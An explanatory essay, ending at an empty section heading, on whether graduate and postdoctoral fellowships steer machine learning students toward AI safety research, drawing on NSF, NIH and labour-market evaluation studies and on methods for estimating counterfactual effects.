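# Whether graduate fellowships steer machine learning students toward safety research

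## What a fellowship changes for a PhD student, and what counts as steering

A graduate fellowship pays a named PhD student's living costs, and often tuition, without requiring the student to work on a supervisor's grant. Foundations and AI companies offer such fellowships to students of machine learning, the study of computer systems that learn from data. Some also fund short research fellowships, which are mentored programmes that last weeks or months and don't lead to a degree. One aim of this funding is to bring more people into safety research, which is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (reliable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and human oversight.

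It is hard to tell from fellows' later careers whether the money steered them toward safety research, because a student who applies for a safety fellowship probably has some interest in safety already and might have worked on it with other funding. No published study compares the winners of an AI safety fellowship with similar applicants who were turned down. The best causal evidence comes from science funding in general, and applying it requires knowing how PhD students ordinarily get their funding and topics.

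### How science PhD students are paid

Most US PhD students in science and engineering live on an assistantship, which pays them to teach or to do research on a supervisor's project. In the 2018 Survey of Earned Doctorates, a national survey of people completing research doctorates, 36 percent relied mainly on a research assistantship and 21 percent on teaching (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021, *Training across the academy*). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* shows a higher research share for people who finished in 2024. But its research category also includes traineeships, internships and clinical residencies, so the apparent rise may not reflect any change in practice.

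| Main source of support, 2024 doctorates (percent) | All science and engineering | Computer and information sciences | Mathematics and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship or traineeship | 42.2 | 57.7 | 15.8 |
| Teaching assistantship | 19.5 | 15.9 | 63.1 |
| Fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant | 23.8 | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| Own resources | 11.3 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Employer or other | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

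About one in seven new PhD graduates in computer science had a fellowship as their main source of financial support. The share was 20.0 percent among citizens and permanent residents and 11.4 percent among students on temporary visas, who made up well over half of the field's PhD graduates.

PhD students rarely rely on a single source of funding. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Federal Funding of Doctoral Recipients*, linked the doctorate survey to payroll records at seven US research universities for people who graduated in 2011 and 2012. Of the 8,931 graduates, 68 percent reported a research assistantship at some point and 64 percent a fellowship or scholarship, so many had both. In computer science, 156 of 234 had drawn pay from federal research grants during their last two years. Across all fields, students with federal pay received it for an average of ten of those 24 months.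 A fellowship usually replaces an assistantship for part of a degree, and the student may depend on a supervisor's grant before or after it.

That dependence limits the choice of topic because a funding agency pays for a particular project. The US rule is in *Scholarships, student aid costs, and tuition remission*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A university may pay a student for work on a federal award only if the student is "conducting activities necessary to the Federal award", and the pay must depend explicitly on that work. A student whose stipend comes from a grant for medical imaging cannot spend the paid hours on interpretability, even if interpretability seems more important. Teaching pay has no such condition. Teaching takes up the student's time but leaves the topic open, at least formally, which matters for anyone who comes to machine learning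 through a statistics department.

Money also affects who supervises whom. *Doctoral advisor selection processes in science, math, and engineering programs* examined 55 US doctoral programmes using student handbooks and interviews with programme directors. It found that engineering programmes tend to decentralise the matching of students to advisers by funding students from different sources.

### How students come to their topics

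*Drivers of Research Topic Selection for Engineering Doctoral Students* (Mosyjowski, Daly and Peters, 2017) is the closest look at topic choice, based on interviews with 53 engineering PhD students at 19 US universities. The paper classes 18 of them as following their own interest. Ten had a topic assigned by their adviser, and three began on an assigned project but later picked their own. Another 12 found a topic that suited them within limits set by funding or an employer. The other ten chose freely, but for reasons other than the subject itself, such as finishing quickly or building a reputation.

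The figure of 18 probably overstates how much freedom an ordinary student has. The researchers deliberately recruited about half their sample from people who had returned to university after five or more years away, and they made up 13 of the 18. Of the 26 who had gone more or less straight into a PhD, only five were following their own interest. Everyone in the sample was a volunteer, and computer science was only one of the fields included, so the proportions are at best a rough guide for machine learning.

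Individual cases in the interviews are more useful for thinking about fellowships. One student with a National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowship said her freedom came partly from not being on her adviser's grant. Another fellow could in theory research anything, but he felt too new to pick a project and asked his adviser for one. A third student, for whom no fellowship is mentioned, had almost complete autonomy because the senior professors he worked with had plenty of money. A fellowship may change very little for a student in a laboratory like that.

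Students' interests can also change after they choose a topic. One student took a topic because it was funded and his adviser believed in it, and he was enthusiastic about it within a day or two. A student who picks safety for the stipend may likewise come to care about it, which makes a funder's task easier, but students can also come to care about topics unrelated to safety in the same way.

### How a fellowship could steer a student

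A fellowship most directly frees a student from having to work on an adviser's project. A fellow does not need a salary from the adviser's grant, so the adviser has less reason to insist on the grant's topic. Graddy-Reed and colleagues surveyed a random sample of winners of the NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, along with runners-up and advisers. One winner described the award as "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". This freedom does not in itself steer students toward safety research, because a student on a safety grant can use it to leave the field just as a student on a computer vision grant can use it to enter.

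A topic-restricted fellowship, open only to people who will work on a stated subject, gives students a reason to choose that subject. A fellowship restricted to safety should matter most to undecided students, because it makes safety the better-paid or more secure option. How much it changes their research depends on how broadly the funder defines the subject. If the definition is broad, a student already writing a thesis on robustness can describe it as safety research and accept the fellowship without changing the work.

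A fellowship also protects a student's income if a project fails. The stipend continues for the term of the award even if the main idea does not work, which should make it easier to take on an uncertain project. One NSF fellow reported doing "higher-risk higher-reward research" as a result. But a fellow still has to finish a thesis and find a job, and a stipend does little to change a student's preference for a well-defined project or quick progress. Mosyjowski and colleagues interviewed a student who chose the better defined of two funded projects on a friend's advice, because he could already see what the chapters would look like. Another student, who was free to choose almost any topic, looked for one on which he could make progress right away.

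The prestige of a fellowship may steer students later in their careers. Winning a competitive award gives employers and possible collaborators a reason to take a student seriously, and an award with "safety" in its title may attract safety employers in particular. Runners-up also get some of this prestige, because the NSF publishes its list of honorable mentions, who receive no money.

Contact with a community is the easiest influence for funders to build into a programme, through workshops, mentors and other fellows, but funding alone does not guarantee it. One NSF fellow told Graddy-Reed and colleagues of meeting young scientists from all over the country. Another said their department did not support the proposal and they had no network among the awardees, "so it felt isolating". An assistantship has restrictions, but it gives a student a research group and practice in building datasets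 and drafting papers. A fellow who leaves the adviser's project may lose some of that training. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents commented on benefits, 7 percent commented on drawbacks, and the rest were neutral.

Applying can also have an effect. One runner-up said that writing the application helped clarify their research interests. If drafting a safety proposal turns some applicants towards the subject, a programme also steers people it doesn't fund, and comparing winners with losers will miss that part of its effect.

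### Topic, risk, career and the agenda of the field

"Steering" can refer to a change in a student's topic, risk-taking or career, or in the agenda of the field. A student's topic is visible in the thesis and papers. Risk-taking is the student's willingness to try something that may well fail, and researchers have to infer it from signs such as the novelty of the work or the spread between hits and failures. Career means the job after the degree and later jobs. The agenda of the field is the share of its total effort that goes to a given problem.

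Thesis topics, careers and research agendas can change independently. A fellow may write a safety thesis and then build advertising systems, while a classmate on an ordinary grant may move into safety after graduating. A research agenda can also shift without any student changing course. One adviser in the NSF survey called a student's fellowship an opportunity "to branch out my research in a new direction", which could affect everyone who later joined that laboratory. Conversely, ten fellows may move into safety while ten other people leave it, so the number of people working on safety stays the same.

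Chang and colleagues say that research funding sets priorities for the fields in which graduate students work, and they find a strong correlation between federal funding and the fields that new researchers enter. They note that their analysis is descriptive. Funding may draw students into a field, but agencies may also fund fields that students are already entering.

### Counting additional researchers

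The counterfactual is what the same person would have done without the fellowship. Nobody can observe it for someone who won. British economists who appraise public spending call the gap between the actual result and the counterfactual "additionality", and the Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) sets out the arithmetic for housing and local growth schemes in England. In one of its examples a scheme provides 200 training places, of which 25 percent would have existed anyway. Those 50 are "deadweight", and the scheme has added 150. (The Homes and Communities Agency now operates as Homes England, and the government's website lists the guide as withdrawn because it is no longer current. The subtraction has not dated.)

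In another of the guide's examples, employment in an area rises from 8,000 to 20,000 after an intervention, a gain of 12,000 jobs. The intervention added only 5,000 of those jobs if employment would have reached 15,000 anyway, but it added 15,000 if employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000. Counting safety researchers before and after a fellowship programme can likewise overstate or understate its effect, and almost any programme will look good if the field is growing for other reasons.

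Two further terms are needed for fellowships. A selection effect is a difference between fellows and other people that existed before the award and explains their later paths. If a committee picks the applicants most committed to safety, many of them will end up in safety whatever the stipend did. Displacement occurs when a fellow takes a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. Putting these together gives:

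additional researchers = fellows × (share in safety with the award − share in safety without it) × (1 − displaced share)

Take an invented programme with 50 fellows, of whom 80 percent, or 40 people, later do safety research. Suppose that 70 percent of the same people, or 35, would have done so without the award. The fellowship has changed the path of five. Suppose also that two of those five hold jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have taken, a displaced share of 40 percent. The programme has then added three researchers:

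50 × (0.80 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.40) = 3

At $138,000 each, the full value of an NSF graduate fellowship in 2021, 50 fellowships cost $6.9 million. That is $172,500 for each fellow in safety research and $2.3 million for each researcher added by the programme. If only 30 percent would have done safety work without the award, the programme adds 15 people at $460,000 each. In both cases, an annual report would show 80 percent of fellows in safety research.

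The displaced share applies only to fellows whose path the award changed, since the others would have competed for the same jobs anyway. It should also count only cases in which the person who missed out on the job leaves safety research, rather than finding another safety post. Displacement is probably lower during the PhD than at hiring, because a fellow's funding can create an extra place, whereas a laboratory with one vacancy hires one person.

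A French experiment on job-placement help for young, educated job seekers shows how large displacement can be. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly set the proportion of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. After eight months, the people assigned to the programme were more likely to have stable work. The gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who had received no help, especially where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

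Fellowship studies can go wrong in the same way. If a fellow beats a runner-up to a safety post because of the award, comparing the two makes the fellowship look very effective, even though the number of safety researchers hasn't changed. The French team could detect this because they could compare many separate labour markets. Safety research has far fewer employers, and they recruit from much the same pool.

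The formula is a simplification because it counts people at only one date. The Homes and Communities Agency also counts an effect as additional when it happens sooner or to a higher standard than it otherwise would. A fellow who enters safety research in 2026 instead of 2029 adds three years of work, even if a survey in 2035 finds no difference. Fellows who later supervise students may also add people whom the formula leaves out.

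### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

A matched comparison pairs each winner with someone who looked similar beforehand and did not win. Graddy-Reed and colleagues first paired NSF fellows with honorable mentions of the same gender, in the same graduate department, from the same type of undergraduate college and from the same or an adjacent award year. Some differences remained, such as the 15 percent of fellows who had already published, compared with 12 percent of honorable mentions. The researchers then matched the students again on factors including earlier publications and the adviser's gender, which left 3,678 students. Matching removes only the differences that appear in the records. For a safety fellowship, the most important difference is how much each applicant already wanted to do safety research, which is hard to judge from a publication list.

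A near-miss comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity, uses the funder's ranking. Suppose a committee scores applicants out of 100 and funds everyone with 80 or more. Applicants at 79 and 81 are likely to be very similar, and which side of the line they fall on is partly luck. If the proportion who later do safety research jumps at 80, the award is the likely cause. The method requires scores, a cutoff that the committee followed, and enough people close to it. The NSF's public lists give names and award status but no scores, so outsiders cannot run the test from them alone. A programme with ten fellows a year would take a long time to produce enough cases.

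The result also applies only to applicants near the cutoff. Those at the top of the ranking may be so committed that the award changes nothing for them, while those near the cutoff may be undecided. For a funder deciding whether to add places, applicants near the cutoff are the right ones to study because they would get the new places. Their response is weaker evidence of what the whole programme has achieved.

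When there is no usable score, researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of an award with an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a person's chance of an award and has no other connection with what the person does later. Suppose a funder assigns applications at random to two panels, and one funds 40 percent of them while the other funds 20 percent. Years later, 50 percent of the generous panel's applicants are in safety research, against 46 percent of the strict panel's. A 20-point difference in award rates produced a 4-point difference in the share doing safety research, so the estimated effect of an award is 4 divided by 20, or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies to the applicants whose award depended on which panel they were assigned. If the generous panel also gave better written advice, the estimate would mix the effect of the advice with that of the money.

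The cheapest method is to ask fellows what they would have done without the programme. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) checked similar answers against estimates from three randomised evaluations of US employment and welfare programmes. In two of them, participants' opinions of how much the programme had helped bore essentially no relation to its estimated effect on them. The third showed a modest positive relation, mainly among older participants. Many respondents seemed to rely on rough signs, such as how much help they had received or whether their situation had improved since they joined.

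For similar reasons, a fellow who took up safety research after winning an award could easily credit the award. Nobody has run the same check on research fellows, though, and PhD students may judge their own plans better than job seekers judge their earnings prospects. Smith and colleagues suspect that the third programme did better because of how its survey worded the question, so more careful wording might get more useful answers.

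## NSF fellows compared with applicants who just missed

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship is the largest graduate fellowship programme in the United States. Fellows choose their own topics, which makes the programme a good test of whether three years of unrestricted support changes what students do during and after the PhD. It can't show what happens when a funder reserves money for one subject.

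Applicants send a two-page research statement, a three-page personal statement, reference letters and transcripts. Panels of scientists pick roughly the top fifth, and the NSF divides this group into winners and honorable mentions. Graddy-Reed and colleagues argue that panels have little information about applicants so early in their careers, so the two groups should have fairly similar research potential. Their final sample has 1,836 winners and 1,842 honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005. They followed each student's publications from five years before the award to ten years after it.

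### Degrees, first jobs and papers

Winners were slightly more likely to finish the PhD and to start their careers in a university.

| Outcome | Winners (percent) | Honorable mentions (percent) | Estimated effect of award (points) | 95 percent range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a PhD | 87 | 82 | +2.5 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| First job: postdoctoral post | 47 | 41 | +5.7 | 2.2 to 9.2 |
| First job: academic research | 54 | 48 | +4.3 | 0.6 to 8.0 |
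| First job: tenure-track post | 11 | 11 | −1.0 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| First job: research of any kind | 86 | 87 | −1.2 | −3.7 to 1.3 |

The job categories overlap. The estimated effects adjust for earlier publications, gender and features of the graduate department, and the ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The adjusted gap in PhD completion is half the unadjusted gap of five points. This suggests that part of the unadjusted gap reflects who was selected for the fellowship, although some of the difference may arise because the model leaves out students with incomplete records.

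The award had no measurable effect on whether students went into research. It seems to have moved some people who would have done research anyway towards universities and postdoctoral posts. This is a mixed result for a safety funder, because a fellow who takes a postdoc instead of a company research job may be moving towards safety research or away from it. The study recorded only first jobs, so it can't show whether the extra postdocs later became professors.

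The researchers had each student's publication record from before the award, so they could make a stronger comparison between the change in winners' output after the award and the change among matched honorable mentions. Winners gained 0.029 papers on a measure that divides a student's journal articles by the number of authors. The average student scored 0.26 over the whole period, so the gain was about 11 percent. Winners' papers also drew about 4.5 more citations each in their first five years, compared with an average of 32.

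Journal articles are a poor measure of research output in computer science, where conference papers can count for as much or more. When the researchers added conference papers, books and chapters, they found that the award increased output by 0.72 items, compared with an average of 7.5. Winners' co-author networks grew by about 19 percent on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of papers with very long author lists, but the researchers found no effect on the simple number of co-authors.

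The extra papers came mainly from less prolific students. Among the most prolific tenth in each division, the award had no measurable effect on the number of papers. But the researchers ranked students by total publications, including any papers the award had made possible, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

The main estimates pool engineering, the life sciences, the mathematical and physical sciences, and the social sciences, so none is specific to computing. Graduates in these fields have very different careers, with about 32 percent of the engineers starting in academic research, compared with 63 percent of the social scientists. A machine learning student with offers from AI companies may respond to a fellowship quite differently from the average student in this sample.

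### How close the honorable mentions came

Many applicants with honorable mentions were further from winning than the comparison implies. NSF panels put the strongest applicants, whom they highly recommend for a fellowship, in Quality Group 1 and other good applicants in Quality Group 2. The NSF funds some of Group 2 and gives the rest honorable mentions. According to figures in Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, 5,469 of the fellows from 1994 to 2004 came from Group 1 and 4,594 from Group 2. So about 54 percent of fellows had a higher rating than any applicant with an honorable mention.

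The public lists that Graddy-Reed and colleagues used don't include these ratings, so their matching could not account for what a panel saw in a reference letter or research statement. An applicant set on an academic career may write a more convincing application and later look for a postdoc, regardless of who funds the PhD.

The ratings seem to predict who finishes. Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley evaluated the fellowship for the research organisation WestEd in 2002, and Bartolone and colleagues summarise their results. Among students who won or narrowly missed awards between 1979 and 1988, 72 to 75 percent of Group 1 fellows finished, compared with 65 to 69 percent of Group 2 fellows and 63 to 65 percent of honorable mentions. Both groups of fellows received the award, so the award itself can't explain the gap between them. That gap appears to be larger than the one between Group 2 fellows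 and honorable mentions, so comparing all winners with honorable mentions could easily overstate the award's effect.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues also excluded honorable mentions who won in a later year. This keeps the groups distinct, but it probably removes some of the strongest people from the comparison group and makes the award look more effective.

Other features of the study could make the award look less effective. The researchers assumed that applicants with honorable mentions lived on assistantships, but some may have found other fellowships. The study also compares fellows with applicants who received this smaller recognition, rather than with those who were rejected. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige.

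### A closer comparison

The NSF commissioned an evaluation from Bartolone and colleagues at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, who could see the panel ratings. In 2012 they surveyed a sample of 13,055 winners and honorable mentions from 1994 to 2011, and 78 percent replied. To estimate the effect of the award, they left out Group 1 and compared Group 2 fellows with honorable mentions, weighting the answers so that the two groups had similar backgrounds.

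This comes closer to comparing winners with applicants who just missed, but it isn't a regression discontinuity, because the NSF chose among Group 2 applicants with the whole set of awards in mind rather than funding everyone above a set score. The evaluation also counted anyone who eventually won as a winner, a weakness it shares with the later study.

The two studies agree on most points. The NORC team found that fellows were more likely to finish a PhD within ten years, an effect they describe as medium-sized, and that fellows later published more papers and won more grants. Chapman and McCauley's earlier study of Group 2 applicants from 1967 to 1976 also found higher PhD completion among fellows in most fields. The NORC team found no effect on the time taken to finish, but Graddy-Reed and colleagues estimate that winners finished about seven weeks sooner, a difference that was only weakly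 significant.

In the NORC evaluation, the award had no measurable effect on whether a person's first or current job was related to their graduate field, and no clear effect on whether research and development was a main part of their work. These measures are too broad to detect a move from computer vision to AI safety, but they offer no sign that the fellowship redirected many people.

However, the evaluation also found that fellows reported slightly less training in research, teaching and related skills, and were less likely to apply for grants as students. One honorable-mention recipient surveyed by Graddy-Reed and colleagues was glad to have missed the award because "it forced me to raise all of my own funding". The disadvantage in seeking grants doesn't seem to have lasted, since fellows won more grants after graduating.

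### Fellows and their advisers

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no sign that students who won the fellowship drifted away from their advisers, even though the students no longer depended on their advisers' grants. The award raised the chance of publishing with the adviser by 4.2 percentage points. Among students whose advisers had supervised both a winner and an honorable mention, the increase was 7.4 points.

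The most likely explanation is that winners published more papers overall. The share of a student's papers written with the adviser did not change, and winners also wrote slightly more papers alone. Among students of the same adviser, winners did not write significantly more joint papers, and after adjustment they did not keep publishing with the adviser for significantly longer.

These results suggest that fellowship money doesn't lead students to work apart from their advisers. They are weaker evidence about who chose the topic. A joint paper may come from the adviser's grant or from the student's own idea, and co-authorship can't distinguish the two where advisers put their names on most of their students' papers. The results are still a reason for a safety fellowship to consider who advises its fellows, because a fellow who keeps writing papers with an adviser uninterested in safety may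 find it hard to move far from the adviser's subject.

### Topic and risk

Graddy-Reed and colleagues did not measure research topics or test whether the award changed them. They matched people by field, comparing chemists with chemists, for example. A researcher could run such a test with their dissertation records, advisers' names and details of 90,908 publications, by measuring how far each thesis departed from the adviser's earlier papers. They used the records to count papers, citations and co-authors and to date degrees.

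The best evidence on topic choice comes from a survey by Bartolone and colleagues. They asked fellows and honorable mentions how much opportunity they had to choose their research projects, and fellows' answers were slightly higher, by 0.10 standard deviations. The average fellow therefore reported more choice than about 54 percent of honorable mentions, compared with the 50 percent expected if the award made no difference.

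The survey found no sign that fellows used this freedom to change direction. They were no more likely than honorable mentions to change their field of study or to report doing interdisciplinary research. They didn't find it easier to change departments, and the main estimate showed no difference in the ease of changing advisers. Only about 8 percent of fellows from the 1990s and early 2000s reported changing fields. However, a student can change topic a great deal without leaving a field, and most moves into AI safety would happen within computer science.

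Fellows themselves describe a larger effect. Some told Graddy-Reed and colleagues about choosing their own direction or taking bigger risks, and another winner described the "flexibility to pursue dynamic interdisciplinary research interests". Caltech's *NSF graduate research fellowships 2025* similarly quotes a statement that fellows can explore "bold and risky research ideas" because they depend less on an adviser's funding.

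The survey results and the personal accounts could both be right. A fellowship that matters a lot to a few students and very little to the rest would have a small average effect, and the fellows whom Mosyjowski and colleagues interviewed differed in how much they used their freedom. The accounts may also come from an unusual group. Graddy-Reed and colleagues quoted both students and advisers, but only 114 students answered the open question. The fellow who reported doing higher-risk work said it had succeeded, and people whose risky work failed may have been less willing to reply.

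Another reason for caution is that fellows and faculty in the WestEd evaluation thought the award shortened the time to a degree, but fellows and the comparison group both took 5.5 years on average. The NORC question about choosing projects is less open to this error because respondents described their own situation rather than judging what the fellowship had done for them.

These studies didn't measure risk directly, but their publication figures allow a rough check. Seventy-nine percent of winners published at least once, compared with 72 percent of honorable mentions. If winners had taken on many more projects that were likely to fail, more of them might have ended up with no papers. The spread in total citations, another possible sign of risk, was nearly the same in both groups relative to the average. Winners averaged 238 citations with a standard deviation of 512, and honorable mentions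 averaged 160 with a standard deviation of 324. These figures suggest that any change in risk-taking was modest, but they don't rule out riskier work, because a failed idea can still produce a paper and winners may have been stronger students to begin with.

### Who applies

The prospect of a fellowship may also draw people into graduate school. In *Supporting "the best and brightest" in science and engineering*, Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009) used NSF fellowship application records going back to 1952 and found that higher stipends attracted more applicants. They concluded that raising stipends could draw in talented students who would otherwise choose other careers.

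A safety fellowship with a generous stipend may attract able students who had never considered the subject. It may also attract people who mainly want the stipend, and the funder then has to judge from a short application which applicants will stay.

How strongly students respond to a fellowship should depend on their other options. The NSF stipend rose from $15,000 in 2000 to $32,000 by the time of the NORC evaluation. Even so, about half of recent fellows in computing and most physical sciences and engineering fields told the evaluators that other fellowships were more desirable, mainly because of higher pay or greater prestige. In psychology and the social sciences, the share was below 10 percent. Strong computing students appear to have had good alternatives, so one more fellowship probably changes less for them than for psychology students.

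A fellowship can also affect people who never apply for it. University administrators told the NORC team that NSF money for fellows freed other funds for students without fellowships. If a student in a computer vision laboratory wins a fellowship and moves to interpretability, the adviser may use the money saved to hire another computer vision student. Safety research would then gain a person without computer vision losing one, at least while the grant lasts.

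### The turn towards AI in 2025 and 2026

According to the preprint *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards*, the NSF fellowship had for decades been broadly neutral between fields, and the number of winners in each had depended mainly on the number of applications. In April 2025 the NSF made 1,000 awards instead of the 2,300 it had projected. In June it added 500 more, which strongly favoured AI and quantum science and included none for the life sciences, which had received the most applications.

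The NSF then expanded the programme sharply, making a record 2,599 awards from almost 14,000 applications in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. The article's figures show that AI and quantum science each received more awards but a smaller share of the total, though the article, which first appeared in *Nature*, describes both fields as big winners.

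| Category | 2025 awards | Share (percent) | 2026 awards | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or machine learning | about 88 | 5.9 | 103 | 4.0 |
| Quantum science | about 38 | 2.5 | 53 | 2.0 |
| Fields under the engineering directorate | 406 | 27 | 914 | 35 |
| Fields under the biology directorate | 214 | 14 | 486 | 19 |
| All awards | 1,500 | 100 | 2,599 | 100 |

The 2025 figures for AI and quantum science are calculated from the reported increases of 17 and 39 percent, and the table leaves out several fields. Biology recovered some of its share but stayed below the 21 to 27 percent it had received in other recent years. The AI row probably undercounts fellows who work with machine learning, since robotics or statistics students may be listed under another heading.

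The pool of applicants also changed, so the 2026 shares partly reflect who was able to compete. Starting with the 2026 round, second-year graduate students could no longer apply. According to Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes in US research funding, this shut out students who had withdrawn earlier applications because they expected another chance. The NSF also returned at least 65 applications without review. Eos' *Graduate Students NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being Returned Without Review* reported that the proposed research seemed to fall within the eligible fields, while the NSF said the number of returned applications had not changed substantially.

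### Moving awards and moving students

In 2025, the NSF chose more of the applicants who were already interested in AI and fewer of those interested in biology. This doesn't show that students moved into AI, because the June awards went to people who had already applied and so could not have changed what they proposed to study. Many of the biologists who missed out could still do a PhD on an assistantship, as honorable mentions had done for years.

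Suppose, based on the estimates by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, that the award raises PhD completion by 2.5 percentage points in both biology and AI. If the NSF moved 100 fellowships from biology applicants to AI applicants, AI would gain two or three PhD graduates and biology would lose the same number, even though the number of fellows in each field would change by 100.

The effect could be larger if AI laboratories used the money they saved on fellows to take on more students. It could also grow over time if undergraduates noticed that AI applicants had better odds and changed their plans. That change of plans would be the kind of steering that matters to a safety funder, and payments tied to a field are meant to produce it. It would be hard to detect in the award lists, because a biologist who uses machine learning could apply under an AI heading without changing their research. The NSF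 does not publish the names or fields of unsuccessful applicants apart from honorable mentions, so outsiders can't easily tell a change in applications from a change in selection.

Even if students do move into AI, safety research might not gain anyone, because an AI fellow can work on any AI topic. The June 2025 awards may eventually help show whether flexible funding leads students to safety research. They went to AI applicants who had missed out in April and who, in an ordinary year, might have received only an honorable mention. With access to the panel ratings, researchers could compare these fellows with AI runners-up from earlier years and read both groups' theses to see how many turned to safety. They would have to account for the rapid growth of interest in AI safety since those earlier years, which could increase the number of safety theses regardless of the fellowship.

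## Training awards and later careers: evidence from biomedicine and early-career grants

The NSF comparisons lacked a score for each applicant. Biomedical research has better records because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main US funder, keeps review scores for many of the applicants it rejects. Economists have used these scores to study whether an award keeps young scientists in research. Most of the awards go to people who already have a doctorate, and the evidence on PhD students is less favourable to fellowships.

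### Fellowships against assistantships

A biomedical PhD student may be funded by an assistantship, a fellowship or a traineeship, which is a place paid for by a university's training grant. An NIH taskforce recommended moving students from assistantships to fellowships and traineeships. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, examined the likely consequences using surveys of biomedical departments and their new PhD graduates. They found that graduates funded mainly by research assistantships were more likely to take research-focused jobs than former fellows and trainees. Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, report the gap between assistants and fellows as 4.6 to 11 percentage points.

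Simply comparing the careers of students with different kinds of funding could mislead, because students and supervisors influence who gets which kind. A student set on laboratory work may seek out a supervisor with a large grant, and would have gone into research anyway. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari used instrumental variables to address this selection problem. One possible instrument is a change in the number of training places the NIH funds in a department. If a department gains places for reasons unrelated to its students, and fewer of its graduates then go into research, the type of funding is a likely cause. This reasoning fails if the departments that gain places also tend to attract students who want to teach or work in policy.

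The study also found that extra fellowships and traineeships raised total enrolment, particularly of women. Some of the additional students may have been less sure about research, so the share entering research could fall while the number rose. Suppose a department produces 100 PhDs and 70 go into research. If it expands to 110 and 66 percent go into research, the share drops by four points but the field gains about three people.

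Kinoshita and colleagues suggest why assistantships might lead to research jobs. A supervisor's publications depend on the assistant's work, so the supervisor has good reason to train and manage that student closely. A fellow has more independence but may find it harder to become part of a laboratory. These explanations are plausible but untested.

The loss may also be specific to biomedicine. When Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared NSF fellows with honorable mentions across many fields, their estimates made a fall of even four percentage points in entry to research jobs unlikely. Kinoshita and colleagues measured the share of new PhDs who were seeking work and had no specific prospects, among US citizens and permanent residents who graduated between 1977 and 2016. In engineering, which in their data includes computer science, the share was 15.8 percent for people supported mainly by fellowships,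 17.8 percent for research assistants and 23.7 percent for teaching assistants. In biology, fellows did slightly worse than research assistants, at 16.4 against 15.7 percent. These figures give no sign that fellowships hurt computing students in the job market, but they are not adjusted for universities' tendency to give fellowships to strong students.

### Postdoctoral fellowships

The NIH's F32 fellowship pays recent doctoral graduates to carry out a proposed project in a mentor's laboratory. Outside reviewers score the applications, and each NIH institute then decides which to fund.

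Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, compared winners with losers among all applicants from 1980 to 2000, using both ordinary regression and regression discontinuity at each institute's cutoff score. Both methods gave an increase of about one publication, or 20 percent, over the next five years. This agreement suggests that the ordinary regression had not simply picked up the winners' earlier advantages.

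Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that the cutoff is not firm enough for this method. NIH staff told them in interviews that they weighed each application against the institute's priorities after reviewers had scored it. Between 1996 and 2008, about one application in eight received a decision that did not match its score, and in some funding rounds it was one in five.

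They therefore matched funded applicants with unfunded ones who had similar scores, after dropping the weakest applications and the smallest institutes. The sample was 13,653 people, and the outcomes date from at least four years after they applied. An R01 or equivalent grant is the NIH's main award for independent researchers.

| Outcome | Effect, matched on score alone (points) | 95 percent range | Effect, matched on score, background and institute (points) | 95 percent range |
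|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won any NIH research project grant | +4.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 | +6.3 | 4.3 to 8.3 |
| Won an R01 or equivalent | +2.6 | 1.0 to 4.2 | +4.6 | 2.8 to 6.4 |
| Never applied for a later grant | −7.7 | −9.7 to −5.7 | −9.8 | −12.0 to −7.6 |

The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. Before matching, 20.4 percent of funded applicants and 12.2 percent of unfunded ones later won an R01, a gap of about eight points. Roughly half or more of that gap seems to reflect existing differences between the two groups rather than an effect of the fellowship.

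The estimates also depend on the method. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (2018), estimated the effect on R01 awards at 4.6 to 6.1 points. In a stricter check on 8,630 people in the 2023 version, matching applicants on score alone within the same institutes and years gave an effect of 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero. Matching on the full set of characteristics in the same check gave 5.1 points.

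The staff discretion that undermines the cutoff is also a problem for matching. Heggeness and colleagues reply that applicants are similar and that anything missing from the records is unlikely to have influenced the institutes. But staff read the whole application, including the proposal and the reviewers' comments, while the researchers had only a score and some background details. If staff picked the people they expected to succeed, or whose topics suited the institute, those people would probably have won more NIH grants than other applicants even without the fellowship.

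A two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 in 2018. If it raises the chance of an R01 by 4.6 percentage points, the NIH pays for about 22 fellowships, or $2.6 million, for each additional R01 holder. If the increase is only 2.6 points, the cost is $4.6 million. The net cost to the NIH is lower, because many applicants who don't win a fellowship are paid from a mentor's grant instead. However, R01s come out of a limited budget, so some of the measured effect is former fellows winning grants that would otherwise have gone to other scientists.

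### Applying again after a rejection

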